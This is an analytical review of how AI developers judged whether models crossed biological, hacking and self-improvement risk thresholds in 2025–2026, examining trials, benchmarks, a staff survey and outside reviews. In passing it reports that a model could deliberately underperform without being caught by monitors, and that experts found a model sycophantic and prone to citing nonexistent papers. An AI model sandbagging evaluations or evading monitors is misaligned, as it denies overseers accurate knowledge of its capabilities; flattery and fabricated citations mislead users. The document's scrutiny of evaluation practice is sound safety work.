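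The two trials for Claude Opus 4.6 involved experts because Anthropic was trying to rule out a higher threshold. In the creative biology trial, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours over three days to design a novel biological workflow. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat the result as worrying only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to work. The trial also did not show that Opus 4.6 helped more than Opus 4.5.

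The other was the virology protocol trial, for which Anthropic had lowered its cut-off from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8. The group with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, above both cut-offs, so the change did not affect the result.

The averages are a poor guide to progress between models, because Anthropic gave each group a different amount of time.

| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
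|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The groups with more time had fewer critical failures, regardless of which model was newer, so time alone could explain the whole pattern. The control group for Opus 4.6 also had three days, so comparing each model's group with its own control group would largely remove this problem. But Anthropic's cut-off applies only to the number of failures in the group with the model, so an extra day could bring that group closer to the cut-off without any improvement in the model.

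### Results that arrive late

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the trial's last session. In that time, developers released models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which the participants had used. Participants got GPT-5 when less than a third of the sessions remained and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week, so the result mostly reflects models from the first half of 2025. The computer trial had a similar delay. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, halfway through its data collection, and Zhang and colleagues published nine months later, on 26 February 2026.

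The laboratory trial gave a developer deciding whether to release Opus 4.6 a useful baseline for how many novices could do this work without AI, which experts had disagreed about widely. It also showed where the models' help had fallen short, such as in choosing DNA sequences. But it could not rule out that a newer model would help more, and Hong and colleagues warned against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

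A small difference in test scores is weak evidence that a newer model would help novices only slightly more than the model used in the trial. Opus 4.6 scored less than five percentage points higher than o3 on the VCT, but the trial gives little reason to think that VCT scores predict how much a model helps in the laboratory. Participants with access to o3 did not complete more of the work, even though o3 was already far better than virologists on the VCT. Anthropic relied on a similar comparison when it ran its own trials on an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.6, though it was at least comparing two versions of the same model.

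One of the laboratory trial's authors proposed a partial solution in a post for METR (2026). Developers would keep running automated tests on every model, and researchers would run a large trial about every six months to check what the scores mean in practice. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, but one trial could cover several companies' models, and adding another model costs little once the participants are in place.

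Under this plan, a developer could release a model before the next trial and tighten its safeguards if the trial went badly. That works only if the developer still controls the model and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back.

The published trials with 2026 models have mostly involved planning. In addition to the Opus 4.6 trials, Anthropic ran a trial with experts for Claude Mythos Preview. Experts with AI averaged 0.64 on their protocols and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, but graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable. No completed laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to be public.

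Repeating the 2025 trial with 2026 models might not show whether AI helps novices. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' respondents gave a median forecast that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in such a repeat, or about five people in a group of 77. If 6.6% succeed without AI, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling with AI. They would need fewer if they measured progress through the steps, but they would then have to decide how much partial progress matters for a threshold about making a weapon.

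## Developers' threshold decisions

Developers had to choose safeguards for each new model while most automated tests were saturated and the trials were inconclusive. Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards against help with known biological weapons because they could no longer show that their models were safe without them. Anthropic relied mainly on experts to judge whether its models had crossed the next threshold up, and concluded that they had not, even when it admitted that the evidence was unclear. OpenAI had firmer evidence about hacking because its testers could watch a model break into real software.

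### Four possible decisions

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a High and a Critical threshold for each kind of danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the engineering without people. In 2026 Anthropic replaced its CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 thresholds with CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones.

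If a model scores low enough on a suitable test, the developer can rule out that it has crossed a threshold. If no test can rule this out, the developer can treat the threshold as crossed and apply the safeguards it requires, or judge from other evidence that the model has not crossed it. Sometimes the developer finds positive evidence that the model has crossed the threshold and classifies it as having done so.

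| Model and date | Threshold | Decision | Main evidence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | CBRN-3 | Treated as crossed; "cannot clearly rule out" the risk | Virus-acquisition tasks, expert red teams | ASL-3, provisionally |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biology | Treated as crossed, as a precaution | No definitive proof of danger | Those for High |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Google's critical level for CBRN | Not crossed, but early-warning mark reached | Google's own assessment | Precautionary |
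| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CBRN-4 | Judged not crossed; rule-out "less clear" than Anthropic wanted | Expert trial, in which protocols still had critical errors | ASL-3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High, hacking | Treated as crossed, as a precaution | No definitive proof of danger | Those for High |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CBRN-4 | Judged not crossed; ruling it out "increasingly difficult" | Expert trials and red teams | ASL-3 |
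| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | CB-2 | Judged not crossed | Expert trial, sequence-design task | Restricted release |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | CB-2 | Judged not crossed | – | Restricted release, wider biology filters |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | Critical, hacking | "cannot rule out" | Internal tests, expert assessments | Pause on some internal work, stricter isolation |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | Critical, hacking | Designated as crossed | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Limited access to hacking skills, live monitoring |
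| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | High, biology | Treated as crossed, "precautionarily" | Three of four tests above their marks | Those for High |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Critical, biology | Ruled out by tests | Four tests, all short of their marks | Those for High |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, September 2026 | CB-2 | Judged not crossed | Expert red teams | Wider biology filters |
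| Claude Haiku 5.5, October 2026 | CB-2 | Judged not crossed | Automated tests, comparison with stronger models | Those for CB-1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Several | Not ruled out | Google's own assessment | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High, AI self-improvement | Designated as crossed | – | More monitoring and alignment checks |

### Safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of protections against misuse and theft, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. It had not determined whether the model had done so, and called the step precautionary and provisional. Several outside red teams had told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without the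 new safeguards because it judged that the model had not improved enough to need them.

OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use other software, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had already announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching that threshold and had described the safeguards it was preparing. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in hacking, again as a precaution.

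In each of these cases, the developer added protection because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, as the policies intended. But safeguards also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the company's extra checks could slow or stop defensive security work. The broadest biology filters on Anthropic's models restrict research that could do good as well as harm. Applying every safeguard whenever there is doubt would therefore block useful work, which gives developers a reason to keep looking for tests that can still rule out dangerous capabilities.

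### What OpenAI's biology tests could rule out

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two decisions about the same model, one precautionary and one based on tests. OpenAI used four tests for the High threshold in biology and four for the Critical threshold. In the table, the scores in brackets treat refusals as correct answers. A lower score is better on the last test.

| Test | Threshold | Mark | Astra's score |
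|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | High | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | High | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | High | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | High | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Packaging of a gene-therapy virus | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Effects of mutations in a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
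| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI considers the tacit-knowledge and unpublished-protocol tests possibly saturated and may retire both. Safety training also interfered with the tacit-knowledge test. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, well short of the 48 needed to reach the mark. OpenAI then counted 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers as correct, which raised the total to 54. This is a sensible upper bound, because Astra got 38 of the other 44 questions right and at that rate would have got about 14 of the 16 right if it had tried. Still, OpenAI could have measured this ability more directly by testing a version of Astra trained not to refuse, as it did for the Critical tests.

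Astra scored below the mark on the test of errors in published protocols, even with refusals counted as correct. If a novice could not make a weapon without help with such errors, this result alone would have ruled out the High threshold. OpenAI was right not to use it that way, because the model had passed the experts' mark on unpublished protocols, which are supposed to be harder. The low score on published ones probably reflects something particular to that test. OpenAI left open the possibility that laboratory trials would eventually show the High safeguards were unnecessary.

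The four Critical tests did support a rule-out. Three of them were new and used unpublished laboratory data, so Astra could not have memorized the answers. Astra was no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at predicting which virus variants would package their genetic material (0.528 against 0.529). On the human protein, it improved from 0.30 to 0.40 but remained well below the mark.

The threshold scores are the weak point. OpenAI set them for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it called them preliminary. It also acknowledged that the test tasks are simpler or less directly relevant to weapons than the design work they stand in for. Such tasks are acceptable for ruling out a dangerous capability, but nobody knows whether 0.60 is the right score at which to start worrying on the human-protein test, and even 0.40 might be too high.

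A low score is also weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model can hide what it knows. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors, could underperform on purpose without being caught. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra did this on the biology tests, and Astra generally behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, on one of the older Critical tests, Astra identified none of the working protein binders, while its weaker predecessor had scored 7.6%. OpenAI was already replacing that test, partly because some earlier versions of the model had guessed from the name of a software setting that each question had a single correct answer.

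In September 2026, Anthropic also had a new test with room for higher scores. The test used real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and the company estimated that a model able to replace its researchers would score 85%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic (2026). That score is useful evidence that a threshold has not yet been reached, but the 85% is the developer's own estimate, like OpenAI's marks.

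### How Astra became a Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. A model meets the threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

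OpenAI was not certain that Astra was Critical, but for 25 days it handled the model much as if it were. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its reasoning during training and testing. It also held back some training runs for future versions, and restarted the largest on 28 August.

By 1 September, OpenAI had a different kind of evidence. Astra might have memorized parts of the public ExploitBench, so OpenAI built another version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. In sessions led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when a hardened browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened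 operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

On that basis, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. These results are much better evidence than a high score on a biology quiz, because finding and exploiting an unknown flaw is the ability the threshold describes. The browser's maker can also check whether the flaw is real. There is less public evidence of how widely Astra could do this. The threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described one browser and one operating system, so outsiders have to trust its judgement that Astra meets that requirement.

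OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite the Critical designation, having concluded that the model's safeguards reduced the risk enough. It limited access to the most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the hacking restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Once Astra was rated Critical, the main question was whether its safeguards would hold, which requires different tests from those that measure capability.

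In November, OpenAI again found that a model had reached a capability threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to reach High for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6 Astra had missed in September. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical review, quotes these findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17. The reviewer credited OpenAI with admitting the result but doubted that the added monitoring would be enough when it mattered most. The reviewer also worried that the model might be underperforming on the biology tests, because some scores had slipped slightly while the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

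### The 2025 critique of developers' reports

Critics argued in 2025 that the test results in developers' reports mostly did not support the conclusions developers drew from them. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on most of the company's biology tests, yet OpenAI placed it below the High threshold without explaining what result would have changed that decision. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison, and concluded that the model did not yet consistently get people through the main obstacles to making a weapon. Anthropic listed cut-offs for many of its tests but rarely made clear which ones had determined its conclusion.

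The critics also doubted that the companies had brought out their models' full ability. On part of RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR had got 0.51 from an older model, although Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's result on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it counted several attempts instead of one.

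Defenders of the developers can answer that a failed rule-out is supposed to trigger safeguards, and that it did. Anthropic claimed only that its tests no longer proved Opus 4 safe, not that they proved it dangerous, and the narrower claim follows from the published scores. The same defence applies to ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and the High decision for Astra. A developer that applies the safeguards anyway does not need to know precisely what its tests mean, since unnecessary safeguards would inconvenience users without exposing anyone to extra danger.

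This answer does not work for models that a developer places below a threshold, because a high score with no explanation cannot support the claim that a model lacks an ability. The critique was therefore right about o3 and probably about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sonnet 4 is a closer case. Anthropic stressed that the model was less capable than Opus 4, which on its own does not show that it was harmless. But Anthropic also had some direct evidence from a trial in which Sonnet 4 helped people much less than Opus 4 did.

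### "Not crossed" on unclear evidence

The defence fails most clearly for Anthropic's decisions on CBRN-4. In November 2025, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "less clear" than it would like. In its trial with experts, the model was meaningfully more helpful than earlier ones, though the resulting protocols still contained errors that would have made them fail. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had already adopted for the lower threshold.

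To cross Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold, a model had to raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. Besides its doubts about the tests, Anthropic had little understanding of what such programmes lack or how a test result would translate into real help for them, partly because much of the information is not open to a private company. It therefore would not have known what score to worry about, even with perfect measurements.

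Three months later, Anthropic made the same decision about Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated word for word its warning that confidently ruling out its higher thresholds was becoming "increasingly difficult". The autonomy decision for this model rested largely on a staff survey. In May 2025, Anthropic had applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because it was unsure whether the model had crossed a threshold, but it did not do the same in November and February when it was unsure about the next threshold.

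Anthropic had reasons for treating the two thresholds differently. It knew of specific failures in the experts' protocols, whereas in May 2025 it had mainly high scores and warnings from red teams. It also had the safeguards for the lower threshold ready. But neither reason shows that Opus 4.6 could not help a state programme, whose staff could look for the errors and try again. "We judge that it has not crossed" was a defensible opinion, but readers who see only the verdict could easily mistake it for a test result.

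Anthropic had clearer reasons for its CB-2 decisions later in 2026. Expert red teams found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was weak at coming up with new ideas, had poor strategic judgement and misjudged how confident to be on technical questions. Opus 5.5 had not improved on these weaknesses. It sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and it made mistakes that users without relevant expertise did not notice. Anthropic concluded that neither model could replace the scarce human expertise that a novel weapon would require.

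These findings are specific, and another team of experts could check them, but they describe how a model performs with particular people over a short period. An attacker with real expertise might catch the scientific mistakes and supply the new ideas. Anthropic seems to have recognised this in June, when it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, while judging that the model had not crossed CB-2. The two statements are consistent only because CB-2 concerns novel weapons and help that replaces rare expertise.

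Several other decisions depend on the judgement about Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had not crossed CB-2 because it was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, and relied on the same kind of comparison. This saves much expert time and is reasonable if the experts judged Opus 5.5 correctly. If they did not, Anthropic may have been wrong about the weaker models too.

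The comparison also assumes that a model with less ability overall has less of the dangerous ability. But on part of one test, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Claude Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, although it struggled to design new sequences from those predictions. This single result is not alarming, but it is a reason to run at least some expert sessions on smaller models.

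Anthropic reduced the harm a mistaken decision could cause by adding safeguards between the two thresholds. Opus 5.5 and the public version of Mythos 5.1, called Claude Fable 5.1, have filters for known weapons and additional filters that restrict biology research with both good and harmful uses. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have only the filters for known weapons. Anthropic was therefore more cautious with its strongest public models than the yes-or-no verdict on CB-2 suggests.

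Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical levels, with alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches them. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers but stayed below the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also below the critical level, and Google applied precautionary safeguards to both models. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which require assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

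Such a step lets a developer respond to a rising score before it has to decide whether the model is dangerous, but it does not make that decision easier. In its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the company's 217-page safety report. The reviewer complained of scores that a reader had no way to interpret, which had also been the main complaint in 2025, when the documents were much shorter. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that when Google replaced Argon with Gemini 4 Neon in November, it described the new model's protections against severe misuse as equal to those of its larger Carbon model.

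### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic responded to the unclear rule-outs by relying on them less. Under its policy in 2025, a model that reached the entry-level researcher threshold could be used only if the company argued that alignment or monitoring would keep the model from pursuing harmful goals of its own. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic promised to write a "sabotage risk report" making this argument for every later model that was clearly more capable, so that it would comply with its policy whether or not a model had reached the threshold. Opus 4.5 got only a preliminary audit. The report on Opus 4.6 was due shortly after that model's release, so outsiders could not read it beforehand.

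Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 24 February 2026, centers on risk reports, in which the company estimates the overall risk from its models, taking their safeguards into account. Earlier versions required a fixed set of safeguards for each threshold. Anthropic still decides whether each model has crossed thresholds such as CB-2, but that decision now matters less.

The Opus 4.5 card gives the main reason for the change. Models were passing the early tests for the higher thresholds, and parts of those thresholds involved "fundamental epistemic uncertainty", which more testing of the same kind would not remove. A yes-or-no rule works badly under those conditions because it forces a company to choose between a burdensome safeguard and none when nobody knows whether the model has crossed the threshold.

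Critics objected that Anthropic had removed a commitment just as it became hard to meet. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, it would not pause unless it also had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones will set the pace. That may be true, but the same argument applied when the company made the pledge. The change came in the same month that Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its higher thresholds.

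The criticism is strongest on the pause and weaker on the risk reports. For the danger of models acting on their own, Anthropic accepted the old threshold's duty without waiting for proof that a model had crossed it, which is stricter than the old rule. A risk report can also record changes too small for any threshold to register. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models behaving in unintended ways from "very low" to "low" after incidents during hacking tests made it less certain.

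However, outsiders cannot easily hold a company to an estimate. Anthropic went on to release Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 with the new rating, and a reader cannot tell from the word "low" what rating would have prevented their release. Fixed thresholds have faults, but they let the public know in advance what the company has promised to do.

The thresholds also changed, which makes decisions before and after the new policy difficult to compare. The entry-level researcher threshold still applied in February 2026, when Anthropic thought it plausible that models with very good supporting software were close to it. By the autumn, Anthropic was using a threshold for AI that could replace whole teams of leading researchers or greatly accelerate their work. One sign Anthropic looked for was AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own progress. Opus 5.5 did not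 cross this threshold, but that is not evidence that it would have stayed below the old one.

Anthropic's biology threshold also changed. The company's remark that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers comes close to the old CBRN-4 threshold for help to state programmes. CB-2 emphasises novel weapons, so Anthropic could make the same remark and still judge that threshold uncrossed. Anthropic may have had good reasons to prefer the new definition, since it had struggled to say what help to a state programme would look like. But because the definition changed, the series of "not crossed" verdicts from November 2025 to October 2026 can give the false impression that models stayed below one fixed threshold.

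## Staff surveys and expert reviews used in place of saturated tests

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had saturated most of the automated tests for that threshold. METR reviewed the decision and agreed that the risk was very low, but it considered the survey poor evidence for that conclusion. For biological weapons, Anthropic relied on specialists who questioned its models at length. Their sessions revealed weaknesses that a quiz would miss, but the findings are hard to compare across models.

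### The survey of 16 employees

The survey asked whether Anthropic could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months by modestly improving the software and tools around it. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Anthropic reports that 11 of the 16 people chose it, three thought that replacement was likely with the improvements, and two thought the model could already do the job in their field. Some of these five had given other answers that did not fit, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and says each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement.

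Respondents also said the model could not manage itself through a week of ordinary, ambiguous work, did not understand the company's priorities well enough to make trade-offs, and struggled to revise a plan when new information came in. But several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, since with some guidance it sometimes finished a junior researcher's week-long task in less than a day.

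Anthropic's other evidence included records of real work in which Opus 4.6 had failed many research tasks that a junior researcher would have found straightforward. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's models had improved at a fairly steady pace over the previous year or so, though Anthropic had low confidence in that estimate. The company called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

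### What "below 50%" leaves open

If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement, each would have chosen the lowest answer, and Anthropic would have reported the same 0 of 16. It would also have reported 0 of 16 if everyone had thought the chance was 1%. Sixteen estimates of 40% don't combine into a smaller probability, because everyone is estimating much the same thing.

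If "likely" means at least 50%, the five higher answers in the first round put the group's average at about 16% or more, even if the other eleven people saw no chance at all. The average could have been as high as 66%. After the follow-up conversations with those five people, it could be anywhere from zero to about 50%. The conversations therefore removed the survey's only evidence that the average was well above zero.

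The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that Anthropic had asked the wrong question. He argued that a company has not ruled out a threshold if there is even a 10% chance that the model has crossed it. He also wondered how many yes answers would have changed the decision. Anthropic had not fixed a number in advance, but it expected a model above the threshold to get many yes answers from most or all parts of the company.

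By that standard, the survey was more like a rule-in test. Many yes answers would have been good evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, but a lack of them was weak evidence that it had not.

A larger sample would not have solved this problem. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees says yes, up to 17% of all staff might still say yes (at 95% confidence). Surveying more people would narrow that range, but even if a thousand people answered "below 50%", they could all believe the chance is 40%.

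### METR's review

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rated the coarse answers as a significant problem. METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because its trials with software developers had shown how hard it is to get accurate estimates. The survey's figures give some reason for doubt, since respondents' estimates of their productivity gain from the same model ranged from 30% to 700%.

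METR particularly doubted that people could say how much better tools would improve a model they had hardly used. Anthropic had included staff from infrastructure and maintenance roles because the heaviest users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. But lighter users know less about the model, and respondents were partly describing their use of earlier versions. An experimental set-up had also just doubled the model's performance on one research task, and thezvi hoped that everyone who gave an opinion knew this.

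METR considered three other problems minor: the small sample, the leading wording and the selective follow-up. The survey's title included the safeguard level in question, and staff read in the first line that their answers would be a main input to the decision. The key table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months, wording that could have led people to give a low answer.

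Anthropic followed up with only the five people who had rated the model highly, so it could find out if any of them had misread the question, but not if any of the other eleven had. thezvi suspected the conversations amounted to a reminder not to say yes. METR read summaries of them and found no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but questioning only the high raters could still have biased the count.

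METR also found that one of the five had never directly said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply with the others. The correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in the summary of its original review, but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

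METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. This objection would apply even if the survey were perfect. Progress could speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction. A model might do much of that work and still be a poor replacement for a junior employee. In August, Anthropic reported signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

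METR nonetheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this judgment largely on its own test results and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated any important field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed.

Experience from public use comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. The review was also late. METR sent it to Anthropic on 27 April and published it on 8 May, after Anthropic had announced the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which the review explicitly excludes.

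Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the 2024 critique of dangerous capability tests, was much harsher. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he called the reliance on the survey "crazy" and said Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to halt development for a time. The rules in force when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 were less demanding. Opus 4.6 already had the security they required for models above the threshold, and Anthropic was writing the sabotage risk report anyway, which METR (2026) reviewed in March. A wrong verdict would therefore have changed little in practice. thezvi thought the release was right but did not trust the same process to give the right answer for a much stronger model.

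### What experts can find in open-ended sessions

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked more than a dozen virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists and biosecurity researchers to probe the model on every stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to spreading the agent. They found it useful for summarising literature and producing many ideas quickly. They also found it was overconfident, tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, cited papers that did not exist and was bad at telling promising ideas from implausible ones.

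A quiz seldom shows whether a model would abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. An expert can test this by suggesting a flawed plan and seeing if the model goes along with it. An expert can also spend an hour on one weak point, or notice a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to write a question about. This makes expert sessions especially useful for novel weapons, where test-builders don't have a list of correct answers.

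But an expert session can't be rerun like a test. The next panel may include different people, and those who return have learned from the last model how to get more out of the new one. Each conversation also goes differently. If the next model seems more helpful, part of the difference may come from the experts.

Anthropic's findings show how hard it is to measure progress this way. In February its experts described Opus 4.6 as weak on new ideas, overconfident and poor at strategic judgement. In September the company reported nearly the same weaknesses in Mythos 5.1. Models may not have improved in these respects over those seven months, or they may have improved a good deal and descriptions like "poor strategic judgement" may be too coarse to show the change.

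Experts can share a mistaken assumption, too. Before the 2025 laboratory trial, virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed. Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn of the opposite error in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people seldom write down, as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

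The two findings are compatible, because a determined attacker may get further than a student with eight weeks of laboratory sessions. But they make it hard to know how much to rely on an expert's impression of a model. Anthropic says it is uncertain how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge. Adding more experts would not help if they all made the same assumption about this.

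### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

MCNAIR reviewed the September decision on Mythos 5.1 using only public evidence. Its reviewers agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but objected that the decision depended too heavily on slow, subjective work by a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers expected such evaluations to become impractical or outdated as models improve faster, and thought companies' internal use of powerful models would make the problem worse.

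The reviewers could examine one automated test, an RNA design task, more closely. The model could use a million tokens, which the reviewers priced at $50. They priced a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour and estimated that the human participants had received 2 to 10 times the model's resources. (Wages alone, for two to three hours' work, would be 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens, but the model also had a powerful processor.) The reviewers suspected the model would have done better with a larger budget and asked Anthropic to show how the model's score changes with computing power.

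Anthropic could answer that question by rerunning the task with ten million tokens. It would be much harder to find out whether three chemical weapons specialists had gotten the model to perform as well as it could.

The reviewers were most concerned about the lack of outside checks. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, such as those from autonomy, but had disclosed no outside assessment of the risks from chemical and biological weapons.

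### The case for relying on judgement

Anthropic argues that observing a model's effect on its own research could be cheaper than building a fixed set of tasks, and eventually more accurate. The argument has some force. If a test had 20 month-long research projects, and five people each had to complete every project to set a baseline, the baseline alone would take 100 months of skilled work. The builders would also have to give each project a clear goal so that they could grade it, which would remove much of the ambiguity that Opus 4.6 handled badly.

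Companies have no quick, reliable test for human researchers either, so they interview candidates and then watch how the people they hire perform. Managers who have worked with a model for weeks may know things about it that no benchmark measures. The most specific evidence that Opus 4.6 fell short as a junior researcher came from staff who had used it.

Other fields with severe risks also rely on experts, which supports using expert judgement but not the way Anthropic collected it. Nuclear engineers ask specialists to estimate the chance of accidents too rare to estimate from past records, and drug regulators consult committees of doctors and statisticians. When this is done well, the experts are independent of the company seeking approval, and they put their estimates and reasons on record. Anthropic's respondents worked for the company whose decision depended on their answers, and the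 survey did not let them distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance.

### Making judgements checkable

METR recommended that future surveys let people give any percentage, or at least offer an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%. If all 16 respondents had chosen that answer, their average estimate would have been below 1%, although it could still have been wrong. METR also asked that surveys use neutral wording, include more people and report how long each person had used the model.

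Finding more respondents should be possible. In a separate, larger survey about how they used Claude, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported an average productivity gain of 50%. That figure is also self-reported, so METR suggested tracking measures that don't depend on people's impressions, such as research spending or algorithmic efficiency (how much performance developers get from a given amount of computing power). Even before a model could replace anyone, these measures could reveal that research was speeding up.

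Anthropic could fix two other weaknesses with little effort. It could follow up with all respondents, or a random sample of them, instead of only those who gave high answers. It could also say beforehand which result would change its decision. Without such a rule, an outsider can't tell whether two affirmative answers, or even eight, would have changed it.

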